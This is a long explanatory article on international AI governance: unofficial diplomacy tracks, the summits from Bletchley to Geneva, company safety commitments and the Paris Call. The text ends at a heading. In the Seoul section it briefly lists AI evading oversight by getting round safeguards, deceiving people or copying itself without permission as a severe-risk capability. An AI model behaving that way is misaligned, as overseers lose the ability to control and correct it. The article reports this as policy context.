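# How official AI summits and unofficial expert dialogues interact in international AI governance

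## Official talks, Track 1.5, Track 2 and technical networks

International AI governance is the effort of governments, companies and experts to agree on rules, tests and commitments for AI across borders. Its best-known official meetings are the AI summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later summits took place in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in June 2027. The early summits focused on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, which many official texts call "frontier AI". Governments also discuss AI at the United Nations, in the Group of Seven (G7) and in bilateral talks.

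Between these official meetings, scientists, former officials and company staff hold unofficial dialogues, sometimes with serving officials in the room. Expert groups write scientific reports for governments, and government laboratories test AI systems together. Unofficial meetings cannot commit a state to anything, but they can produce wording that ministers later sign, or introduce people who later negotiate with each other. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because most of the unofficial meetings are private.

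### Who attends, and in what capacity

Diplomats and scholars sort these meetings into tracks. Track 1 is official diplomacy, in which participants speak for their governments. Track 2 brings together people outside government, such as academics, former officials and company staff, to discuss a matter between states. In Track 1.5 meetings, serving officials meet outside experts, and the officials usually take part in a private capacity. The United States Institute of Peace uses similar definitions and adds that neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 has the official weight of a meeting between governments. A technical network, by contrast, is a standing group of government or expert bodies that test AI systems or agree on methods together, such as the network of AI safety institutes.

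| Type of meeting | Who attends | In what capacity | Whom the outcome binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Heads of government, ministers, diplomats | As representatives of their governments | Governments, as far as the text goes |
| Track 1.5 | Serving officials and outside experts | Officials usually in private; experts for themselves | Nobody |
| Track 2 | Academics, former officials, company staff | Private | Nobody |
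| Technical network | Staff of testing institutes and similar bodies | As staff, within their institute's remit | Nobody directly; members may adopt the methods |

The last column needs some care because an official text is not always binding. In December 2025 the United States and its partners signed the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, a Track 1 document that is expressly non-binding. A government that signs such a text takes on no legal duty, but it accepts the text as its own, and other governments can hold it to its word. Nobody can hold a government to the conclusions of a Track 2 meeting in this way. According to Carson's *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (2012), the documents that such projects produce settle nothing until officials take them up and agree on them.

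Foreign ministries have distrusted unofficial talks mainly because it can be unclear whether the participants speak for their government. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, was "often somewhat leery" of such talks. He recalled ordering his staff, more than once, to tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some private initiative. Peter Jones, a scholar and organiser of these dialogues, quotes Shultz in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015). Jones thinks it may have been a mistake to include the word "diplomacy" in the name, because the participants do not represent the state and should not try to.

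The line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is less firm than the table suggests. In *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, Kaye (2005) counted a dialogue as Track 2 only if its participants had some access to policymakers, and conceded that this definition came close to what others called "track one and a half". A retired minister who can telephone the current one may have more influence after a Track 2 meeting than a junior official has after a Track 1.5 meeting.

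Some proposals for AI summits use "Track 1" and "Track 2" for two streams of work within a single summit, regardless of who attends or whom they represent.

### Where the terms came from

Unofficial diplomacy is much older than the terms "Track 1.5" and "Track 2". In 1798 a Quaker named Logan went to Paris on his own initiative to talk French officials out of a war with the United States. Congress responded with the Logan Act, which forbids private citizens to conduct diplomatic negotiations with foreign nations. During the Cold War, Soviet and American scientists and public figures met for decades at the Pugwash and Dartmouth conferences. In the mid-1960s, John Burton and his colleagues at University College London began running small workshops for influential people from opposing sides of a conflict.

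Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the term "track two" in *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article on relations between Americans and Russians that he wrote with William Davidson. He defined track two as unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations, and he wanted it to address largely psychological obstacles. He later widened the definition to include work on public opinion and economic co-operation.

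The origin of the term Track 1.5 is less clear. Carson credits it to Susan Allen Nan, a scholar of conflict resolution whose thesis appeared in 1999, while Kaye refers readers to a volume that David Smock edited for USIP in 1998. More importantly, the term has two meanings. The peace scholar Mapendere used it for talks between official representatives of the conflicting parties, convened by a third party with no political office. *Diplomacy and the Complementarity of Tracks*, a set of Knowt study notes on Mapendere's article, gives the example of Jimmy Carter, who mediated between the presidents of Uganda and Sudan in 1999, long after he had left the White House. In the USIP meaning, the participants include both officials and non-officials, and the officials speak in a personal capacity.

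The mix of participants in the AI dialogues matches the USIP definition, though some dialogues are less strict about participants attending in a private capacity. The label also appears in the name of the China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue.

### How a Track 1.5 meeting runs

The Forum for Cooperation on AI is among the longest-running Track 1.5 dialogues on AI, though its organisers prefer the term "multistakeholder". Two research institutes, Brookings in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, founded it in 2019. According to CEPS (2021), it began as a transatlantic dialogue among Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia, Japan and Singapore have since joined, and high-level officials from these seven governments now meet regularly with experts from industry, universities and civil society. China is not a member. By the end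 of March 2026 the forum had reached its 29th dialogue.

The meeting of 23 July 2026 was typical. Beforehand, the organisers sent participants a briefing paper, which Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) later published in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. It reviewed each of the official meetings of the previous weeks and ended with five questions for discussion. One was whether help with building AI capacity or safety should come first in practice. In consultations before a United Nations meeting in Geneva, governments had ranked capacity building first, while nearly every other group had ranked safety first.

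Participants then talked in two panels under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to use what they hear in a meeting but not to reveal who said it. The rule may make it easier to speak freely, which is the reason IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who run such meetings, gives for using it. Less than three weeks later, Brookings published the briefing paper together with a summary that attributes every remark to "one speaker" or "several participants". Some remarks are blunter than what officials usually say in public. Speakers described the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up, as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or roadmap.

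A forum of this kind gives official diplomacy a shared understanding of events, along with proposals that the organisers develop into reports and analysis. The forum's first interim report, from October 2021, made 15 recommendations on regulation, standards and joint research. Nadine Dorries, then the British cabinet minister for digital affairs, praised it at the launch as a "helpful step". Fourteen months later the forum reviewed progress on the recommendations, according to Brookings's list of dialogues. Dorries's praise suggests that the report reached her, but it does not show whether any government acted on it.

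The dialogue on AI that Canada and South Korea held in Seoul on 9 July 2025 was more official in character. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (APF Canada), a research body founded by the Canadian parliament, organised it with South Korea's Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI) and the Canadian embassy, which hosted it. A South Korean vice minister, Ryu Je Myung, and the Canadian ambassador opened the day. According to the programme (APF Canada, 2025), three "semi-open" sessions of 90 minutes each followed, on policy, industry and the Indo-Pacific region. In each, four or five speakers gave talks of six or seven minutes, followed by a moderated discussion and open questions. In a closed session at the end, two rapporteurs reviewed the day, and the group spent 45 minutes on recommendations, such as a memorandum of understanding or a joint working group.

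The programme listed serving officials by name and post, including a director general from Canada's foreign ministry. APF Canada's report on the day named the lead speakers of each session but attributed the points they made to "participants", so readers can tell who was in the room but not who said what. That protection seems to have been enough for participants to make some quite bold suggestions. They broadly supported the idea that Canada should back South Korea's bid for G7 membership more publicly, which only the Canadian government could do.

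The group also asked for a joint roadmap and a second AI dialogue in 2026. A joint study followed in 2025, STEPI's *Economic Opportunities Between Industries Through AI*, which sets out a roadmap for the partnership. The plan for future meetings was less settled. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and Canada Discuss Strengthening AI Cooperation*, the ministry announced that Korea and Canada would meet every year, but on a different advanced technology each time.

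### Four routes from unofficial meetings to official decisions

Scholars of peace processes call the movement of ideas and people into official decision-making "transfer". When Burton ran his first workshops, he expected transfer to happen without planning, because his participants were close to decision makers and he thought the solutions would be obvious. Within a decade, practitioners had concluded that somebody had to plan it. Inclusive Peace (2023) draws on interviews and workshops about the wars in Yemen and Syria to examine what is transferred, who receives it and how. Distinguishing four routes of transfer is useful for AI governance because each leaves different evidence.

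The clearest route of influence is the copying of text from an unofficial document into an official one. Good evidence would be an earlier date on the unofficial document, a distinctive number, definition or phrase that reappears in the official one, and a record that somebody gave the unofficial document to the official drafters. The handover alone is weak evidence. Participants in an India–Pakistan dialogue wrote a paper on options for Kashmir and presented it to both governments, but Kashmir remains in dispute. Testimony from participants is better evidence, though they have an interest in claiming influence. A Jordanian analyst told Kaye that a joint study with an Israeli colleague had influenced the security section of the 1994 peace treaty between their countries. Confirmation would ideally come from the people who drafted that section.

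Participants in unofficial dialogues can also carry ideas into government when they take office. I. K. Gujral and S. A. M. S. Kibria both took part in an unofficial dialogue between India and Bangladesh. Gujral later became India's foreign minister and then its prime minister, and Kibria became finance minister of Bangladesh. Kaye reports that this movement of people helped the two countries settle a long dispute over the waters of the Ganges. Participant lists and appointment dates can establish that someone moved from a dialogue into office, but not that the dialogue made a difference, because organisers deliberately invite influential people, some of whom would have reached high office anyway. Showing that it made a difference requires evidence of what the person did in office, including which issues they took up, whom they called, and whether they pursued a position their government had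 not held before.

Governments sometimes negotiate over a proposal that was first tried out unofficially. The Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians started as Track 2 and had become official by the 1993 accords. In South Africa, according to *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa* (Lieberfeld, 2002), private meetings between white South Africans and the African National Congress fed directly into the government's decisions about negotiating. In such cases, the researcher looks for the point at which people with instructions from their capitals take over the same agenda or draft. Governments may hide that point for years. John Major told the House of Commons that it would turn his stomach to talk to the leaders of the Provisional IRA while his government was already in contact with them through intermediaries, and he explained himself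 only in his memoirs.

The fourth route starts on the official side, when governments commission expert work. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for what became the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations General Assembly has set up a scientific panel whose reports inform its own dialogue on AI. The commission is easy to prove because it is recorded in an official text. It is harder to prove that governments used a report, since a minister can welcome and publish it and then ignore it. The evidence has to come from a later decision that cites the report or that officials can be shown to have changed because of it.

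A resemblance between two documents is not enough to show that an idea travelled by any of these routes, because similar wording has at least three other possible explanations. Both drafters may have read the same third document. Participants in the July 2026 forum, for example, thought that official bodies were converging on the same list of AI risks partly because of a few major scientific reports. The same person may also have worked on both texts. Or the idea may have passed from the government to the unofficial meeting. USIP counts it among the strengths of Track 1.5 that officials can float "trial balloon" proposals there before they enter the official process. Such a proposal appears in the account of the unofficial meeting before it appears in the government's text, even though it came from the government.

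The joint study by STEPI and APF Canada is a good test case for whether ideas pass from unofficial dialogues to governments. Both the study and the report on the Seoul dialogue mention a 20 per cent tax credit for small firms that adopt AI. The study expressly draws on the dialogue and shares two authors with the report, so it clearly took the idea from the dialogue. But the study is also unofficial, so the idea has not passed to government until a government takes it up. Even if a Canadian budget included a tax credit of that size, one would still have to rule out that business groups had asked for it independently.

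Researchers can also miss a real connection, because ideas may pass on without their original wording. Canada and Australia once proposed a security conference for Asia on the European model. Southeast Asian governments found it too Western and created the ASEAN Regional Forum instead. A search for shared phrases would miss the connection between the two.

Jones has worked through the same difficulty with the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Iranians and Westerners had discussed the issue in private for years, some of the negotiators had taken part, and people who knew those talks recognised ideas from them in the deal. Jones still thinks the private talks probably did not cause the deal, but that they made the officials familiar enough with one another for a conclusive negotiation to be possible. More recently, *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements*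 (Jones, 2026) similarly finds that Track 2 rarely leads directly to an official agreement and usually opens channels or gives the parties room to consider new ideas.

Direct transfer is rare. Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, studied Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem and observed one successful transfer to the outcome. In that case, the organisers had carried out their transfer strategies effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information and there was political will, but the organisers controlled only the first of these conditions. Kaye stresses the need for a "mentor", an official with the power to turn an idea into policy and a reason to do so.

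Organisers also face what the literature calls the autonomy dilemma. People close to government can carry ideas into it but tend to repeat its positions, while people further away think more freely but have less access. Kaye saw this particularly among serving officials who attended in a private capacity but still felt obliged to state the conventional line. Track 1.5 may have the same problem because it depends on such officials. The Chatham House rule helps them speak more freely, but it also withholds the names researchers would need to trace an idea from one meeting to the next.

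### Overlapping bodies and lasting ones

Three more terms describe the arrangement as a whole. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international bodies that deal with one subject, none of which has authority over the others. Fragmentation means that a subject is divided among several bodies that have different members and no agreed division of work. Institutionalisation is the growth of fixed mandates, membership rules, calendars, secretariats and follow-up duties that outlast any one host or government.

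Tanner and colleagues recount that within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, AI was on the agenda of the G7 in Évian, a United Nations dialogue in Geneva open to all 193 member states, a separate Geneva summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and a conference in Shanghai at which China gathered signatures for its new organisation. Together, these bodies plainly form a regime complex. Whether it is also fragmented depends on whether they divide the work among themselves. One speaker at the July forum thought the United Nations could at best co-ordinate institutions that already exist. Institutionalisation is separate from fragmentation, because each body can acquire its own staff and rulebook while nobody co-ordinates them. More institutions may even make fragmentation harder to undo.

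Six tests help to judge how far a body has become an institution. The first is whether it has a mandate, meaning a written decision on its purpose and duration. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year mandate, whereas the UN dialogue it informs has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The second is whether it has membership rules or each host draws up its own guest list. France chose to invite the heads of AI companies to the G7 leaders' lunch at Évian, and the next host may not. The third is whether it has a calendar that does not depend on a volunteer. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) described the AI summits as having moved from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process, and this test requires only that they recur.

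The remaining tests are more demanding. A secretariat, the permanent staff who run a process between meetings, needs a budget that does not depend on a single host. Unofficial dialogues are weak here because they rely on grants from foundations and governments; Canada used to fund them but, according to Jones, had stopped by 2015. A follow-up duty requires someone to report on what became of earlier promises. The forum's review of its own recommendations was voluntary, and it would have faced no consequences for skipping the review.

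The sixth test is whether the body survives a change of host or government. Non-officials have an advantage because they do not lose their seats at elections, and Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* recommends unofficial dialogues to donors partly as a hedge against political change. Official processes are more exposed. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, during its G7 presidency in 2023. The process was still running three presidencies later, and officials updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts from their Évian summit that June did not mention it.

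## The AI summit series from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The AI summits have no charter or permanent staff. Each host government chooses the subject, draws up the guest list and leads the drafting of the text that the others sign. The subject has changed with nearly every host, from safety at Bletchley Park to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Each change has affected which outside experts get a hearing and what happens to commitments left over from earlier summits. For example, companies and ministers made two promises in Seoul that were due in Paris, where the host had wider interests.

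| Summit | Theme | Who signed the main text | Leading AI countries that did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | 58 countries, with international and private bodies | United States, United Kingdom |
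| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | More than 80 countries | None |
| Geneva, June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Still to come | Still to come |

### Bletchley Park: safety, by invitation

The British government kept the first summit small, inviting about 150 people, including ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and a few civil-society groups, to talk mainly about the risks of the most advanced systems. Some British politicians objected to inviting China, but it attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories accepted that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

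Before the Bletchley summit, British officials consulted outside experts at events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association, and asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Researchers who worked on severe risks from AI had rarely had this much access to heads of government, but others had very little. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a "missed opportunity" that marginalised the communities and workers whom AI would affect most.

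On the second day, Sunak met several AI companies and a smaller group of governments that did not include China. They agreed that governments should take part in testing powerful new models before and after release. The summit also left later hosts with work to do on the International AI Safety Report, and South Korea and France had agreed to hold the next two meetings. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, nobody disputed that Bletchley had at least started a recurring process for building consensus.

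### Seoul: two promises with a deadline

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration with an annex, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. China did not rule out joining later agreements.

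Without China, the ministers could agree on more detail. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. The first is the ability to give non-state groups meaningful help in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or self-copying without permission.

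Ministers then planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model would be severe if nobody took suitable precautions, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. The British government led its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, with this plan. The wording is cautious. Ministers "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, and they named no person or body to do the work.

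The companies made a much firmer promise. Sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, describing the risks it would test its models for and what it would do if the results were bad.

Under the commitments, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and states what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below a threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which sets out the wording, treats this last promise as a strong commitment because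 it puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure. It is also hard for outsiders to check, since the company sets the threshold and decides whether a safeguard is good enough.

The idea came from outside government. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dates the first published frameworks to September 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one before the Seoul summit, and according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* the commitments drew on all three. This is fairly good evidence that the idea reached the official commitments through written documents, because the company frameworks came first and the commitments have the same structure of thresholds and responses. But the three companies also signed the commitments, promising to do something they had already begun, so only the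 other thirteen signatories took on new work.

The companies' commitments let each firm set its own thresholds, so two firms could keep the same promise and still release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The ministers' plan for a common threshold would have given governments a standard for comparing the companies' frameworks. Both the frameworks and the threshold were due at the Paris summit, together with the final version of the scientific report.

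### Paris: action, and five working groups

France, with India as co-organiser, held a much larger event. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes a programme from 6 to 11 February 2025, ending with the official summit. The priorities still included safety, listed under trusted AI systems with a reference to Bletchley and Seoul. They also included sharing the benefits of AI widely, independent access to AI resources, and an inclusive framework for international governance.

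The French government prepared the Paris summit through five working groups, on AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. After the Seoul summit, Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, promised to involve creators, innovators, NGOs and coalitions of smaller nations, according to *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research body. He thought governments should prepare for existential risks to humanity, but he was just as concerned about everyday problems such as bias. More than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 organisations answered a consultation before the Paris summit.

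For many outside experts this was an improvement on Bletchley. A trade unionist or a museum director now had a working group that dealt with their subject months before ministers arrived. Specialists in severe risk lost prominence, because their subject had filled the agenda at Bletchley and was now handled mostly by one group out of five. Unions and charities had called Bletchley a missed opportunity, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the same of Paris for nearly the opposite reason.

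The guest list also affected who signed. Only governments and the EU had signed the main declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. The French presidency's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists 58 countries as signatories, followed by seven international bodies, such as the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It then lists eight more signatories, including the AI company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. The list does not show what any of these eight contributed to the text.

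China and India signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. The US government gave no immediate reason for refusing, though Vice-President J. D. Vance had told the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) quoted a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, who said that the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives" in its national interest. The UK, which had started the summit series, later added that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security.

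Its objection had some basis. The signatories affirmed that AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, trustworthy, and sustainable for people and the planet. In the Gendarmerie nationale's copy of the French text, a footnote limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, as at the earlier summits.

The Paris summit did not produce the planned thresholds for severe risk. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they adopted no proposals for thresholds and did not explain what had happened to the work. The OECD had run a public consultation on risk thresholds in 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, but nobody brought a result back to the ministers who had asked for one. France, the host in Paris, was among the 27 countries that had signed the plan.

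The change of host is only part of the explanation. The scientific report was due before the same summit and went through the same change, yet it came out on time in January 2025. It had a chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a staff to write it. The thresholds plan had neither, so once the French government had chosen its five subjects, no one had the job of pressing for thresholds as a sixth. Even a finished proposal might have failed, because a common threshold needs governments that want to apply it, and by February 2025 the American government openly opposed that kind of agreement.

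### How far the companies kept their promise

No government published an assessment of the companies' frameworks when the deadline came, but the Midas Project (2025), an American nonprofit that monitors technology companies, tracked compliance in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. By its count, which ITU later used, six of the sixteen original signatories had fully met the commitments by 10 February 2025, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

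The Midas Project gave each company a letter grade based on how well its public documents met each component of the promise. Anthropic's B- was the highest, and six companies got an F. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI were among the ten that had not publicly fulfilled every component. A company with good internal procedures but no public framework would have scored badly, which seems fair because publication was part of the promise. The phrase "fully met" in ITU's summary is more favorable than the grades, because the Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including those that passed.

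Several companies published their frameworks at the last moment. Critics noticed that some of these had disclaimers that would let a company drop its safeguards if its competitors had weaker ones. The Seoul text has no such exception. The British government was still adding signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Four more companies eventually joined the original sixteen.

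After the deadline, progress nearly stopped. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from when OpenAI's framework was still labelled "beta" and xAI's "draft", lists eleven companies with a published framework. A later version lists twelve, adding only the chipmaker Nvidia. In late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still lacked a framework of the promised kind. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices.

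The twelve frameworks were also of low quality. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria, and the median score was under 20 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among its competitors would have scored 51 per cent, nearly three times the median.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. It still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also linked the new activity to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. If that is right, the Seoul commitments mattered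 mostly because they got companies used to writing such documents before the law gave them a reason to write better ones.

Companies can also loosen a framework after publishing it. METR's *Published company policies* records nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute considered the policy comparatively detailed but advised Anthropic to reverse changes made in version 3.0 (February 2026). The commitments don't require anyone outside the company to approve such changes.

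### New Delhi: impact, and an American signature

In the week of 16 February 2026, India became the first developing country to host a summit in the series. It replaced the French programme with three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups on skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic development. Before the summit, the government invited suggestions from the public and encouraged hundreds of events in India and abroad.

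The Indian process widened access further than the French one had. Many groups from Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which had barely been represented at Bletchley, could join a working group or hold their own event. But the number of events made it harder for any one expert meeting to get the attention of the declaration's drafters. Again, a single working group covered severe risk, now one of seven. Leading developers made new voluntary promises in New Delhi, on a different subject from those made in Seoul. They would share anonymous data on how people use AI and improve testing in more languages.

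More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and this time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all did. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, had just told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two positions can be reconciled because the signatories endorsed voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. None of these projects gave an international body authority over American companies. Signing required little of the United States, and it allowed India to announce an agreement that France had failed to get.

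To attract so many signatories, the text had to leave out almost anything that a government might later have to explain. The long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that the series was growing stronger. At Seoul, ministers from far fewer countries had agreed to more demanding work, which lapsed within nine months.

### Geneva: a smaller summit

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department covers communications, announced the dates at the United Nations dialogue on AI in Geneva. He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chaired that year, and argued that the UN should itself set an example of open, multistakeholder practice. He said Switzerland's priorities for the summit include involving developing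 countries and linking norm-setting more closely with science, technology and practical use.

The Geneva summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The first half, which presents AI as a source of prosperity and social progress, recalls the Paris and New Delhi summits. The second half, on the conditions for trustworthy and responsible AI, leaves room for the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul, though the Swiss government has not committed to reviving either of the promises made in Seoul. The government wants the summit to lead to partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that outlast the two-day event.

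Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported that the Geneva summit has a budget of about 6 million francs and that the government has decided against a meeting of heads of state and government to save money. Ministers can still sign a declaration, as they did in Seoul. But leaders bring their own advisers, and officials often settle disagreements only because a president is about to arrive. Without that pressure, the Geneva summit may depend more on work that experts and officials have finished beforehand.

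The government also hopes that private companies will pay part of the cost. PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* gives the rule that sponsorship buys no influence over the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results. The rule is sensible but does not cover subtler influence, such as companies' access to ministers during the two days.

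The choice of Fabiola Gianotti as delegate may matter more to outside experts. Gianotti, a physicist, directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will oversee the preparations, help shape the summit's content and recruit prominent participants, while the department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the work inside the government. She knows how an international scientific institution runs from year to year, the kind of experience the series has lacked, so her appointment may turn out to be a case of transfer by a person.

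### The Paris Call: a safety declaration outside the series

On 9 November 2026, nine months after the New Delhi summit, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting outside the summit series on the safety of advanced AI, the subject of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. About 50 people took part, at the Élysée and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the meeting as a continuation of the contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian that June. The participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Bengio, as well as officials from the United Nations and the OECD. Governments, companies and civil-society groups signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

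The signatories made three main commitments. First, they would establish a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with help from the network of AI safety institutes. They would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public collection. Second, developers would disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models, support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Third, governments and companies would share information on serious incidents and consider whether they need a new mechanism for sharing it. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

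The copies of the declaration on government websites list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations, with the list still open. The next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The text also differs: the French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, and the Canadian one does not. Verification, meaning ways of checking that others keep their promises, is among the most sensitive subjects in any agreement between states.

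The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the meeting. The United States had endorsed a declaration of voluntary projects in New Delhi, but it did not sign this one, under which developers accept oversight by national authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. Since Bletchley, the United States and China have not both signed any declaration that deals mainly with severe risk.

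According to the French presidency, the Call was the first declaration to combine commitments from AI companies in support of a co-ordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Governments and developers made their promises in a single document, whereas the Seoul companies had a text of their own. But the companies' part of the Call covers much of the same ground as the Seoul text, and fewer companies signed it. Only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed both. Mistral AI, which METR listed among the firms with no published framework, has now made a second promise on the same subject.

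Critics focused on enforcement. In the Global News article *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the statement's content but that it would never work without regulators and people to follow it up. The Seoul record supports at least his point about follow-up. Twelve of twenty companies published a framework, and the best-known check on them came from a small nonprofit. The Call has no deadline comparable to the one for the Seoul frameworks. It also sets no common limits on risk, so the limits that the Seoul ministers planned to agree on before February 2025 were still missing.

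The signatories credited several earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 meeting in Évian and a United Nations Security Council meeting in September 2026. From the summit series, they credited only the company commitments made in Seoul. They did not mention the Paris or New Delhi declarations, or ask for a review of the Call's outcome at the Geneva summit.

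## The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by a summit

The International AI Safety Report surveys research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Experts who want to influence governments usually have to find an official willing to listen, but countries at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned this report from independent scientists. An interim version and two full editions have come out, each shortly before an AI summit.

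### The order from Bletchley Park

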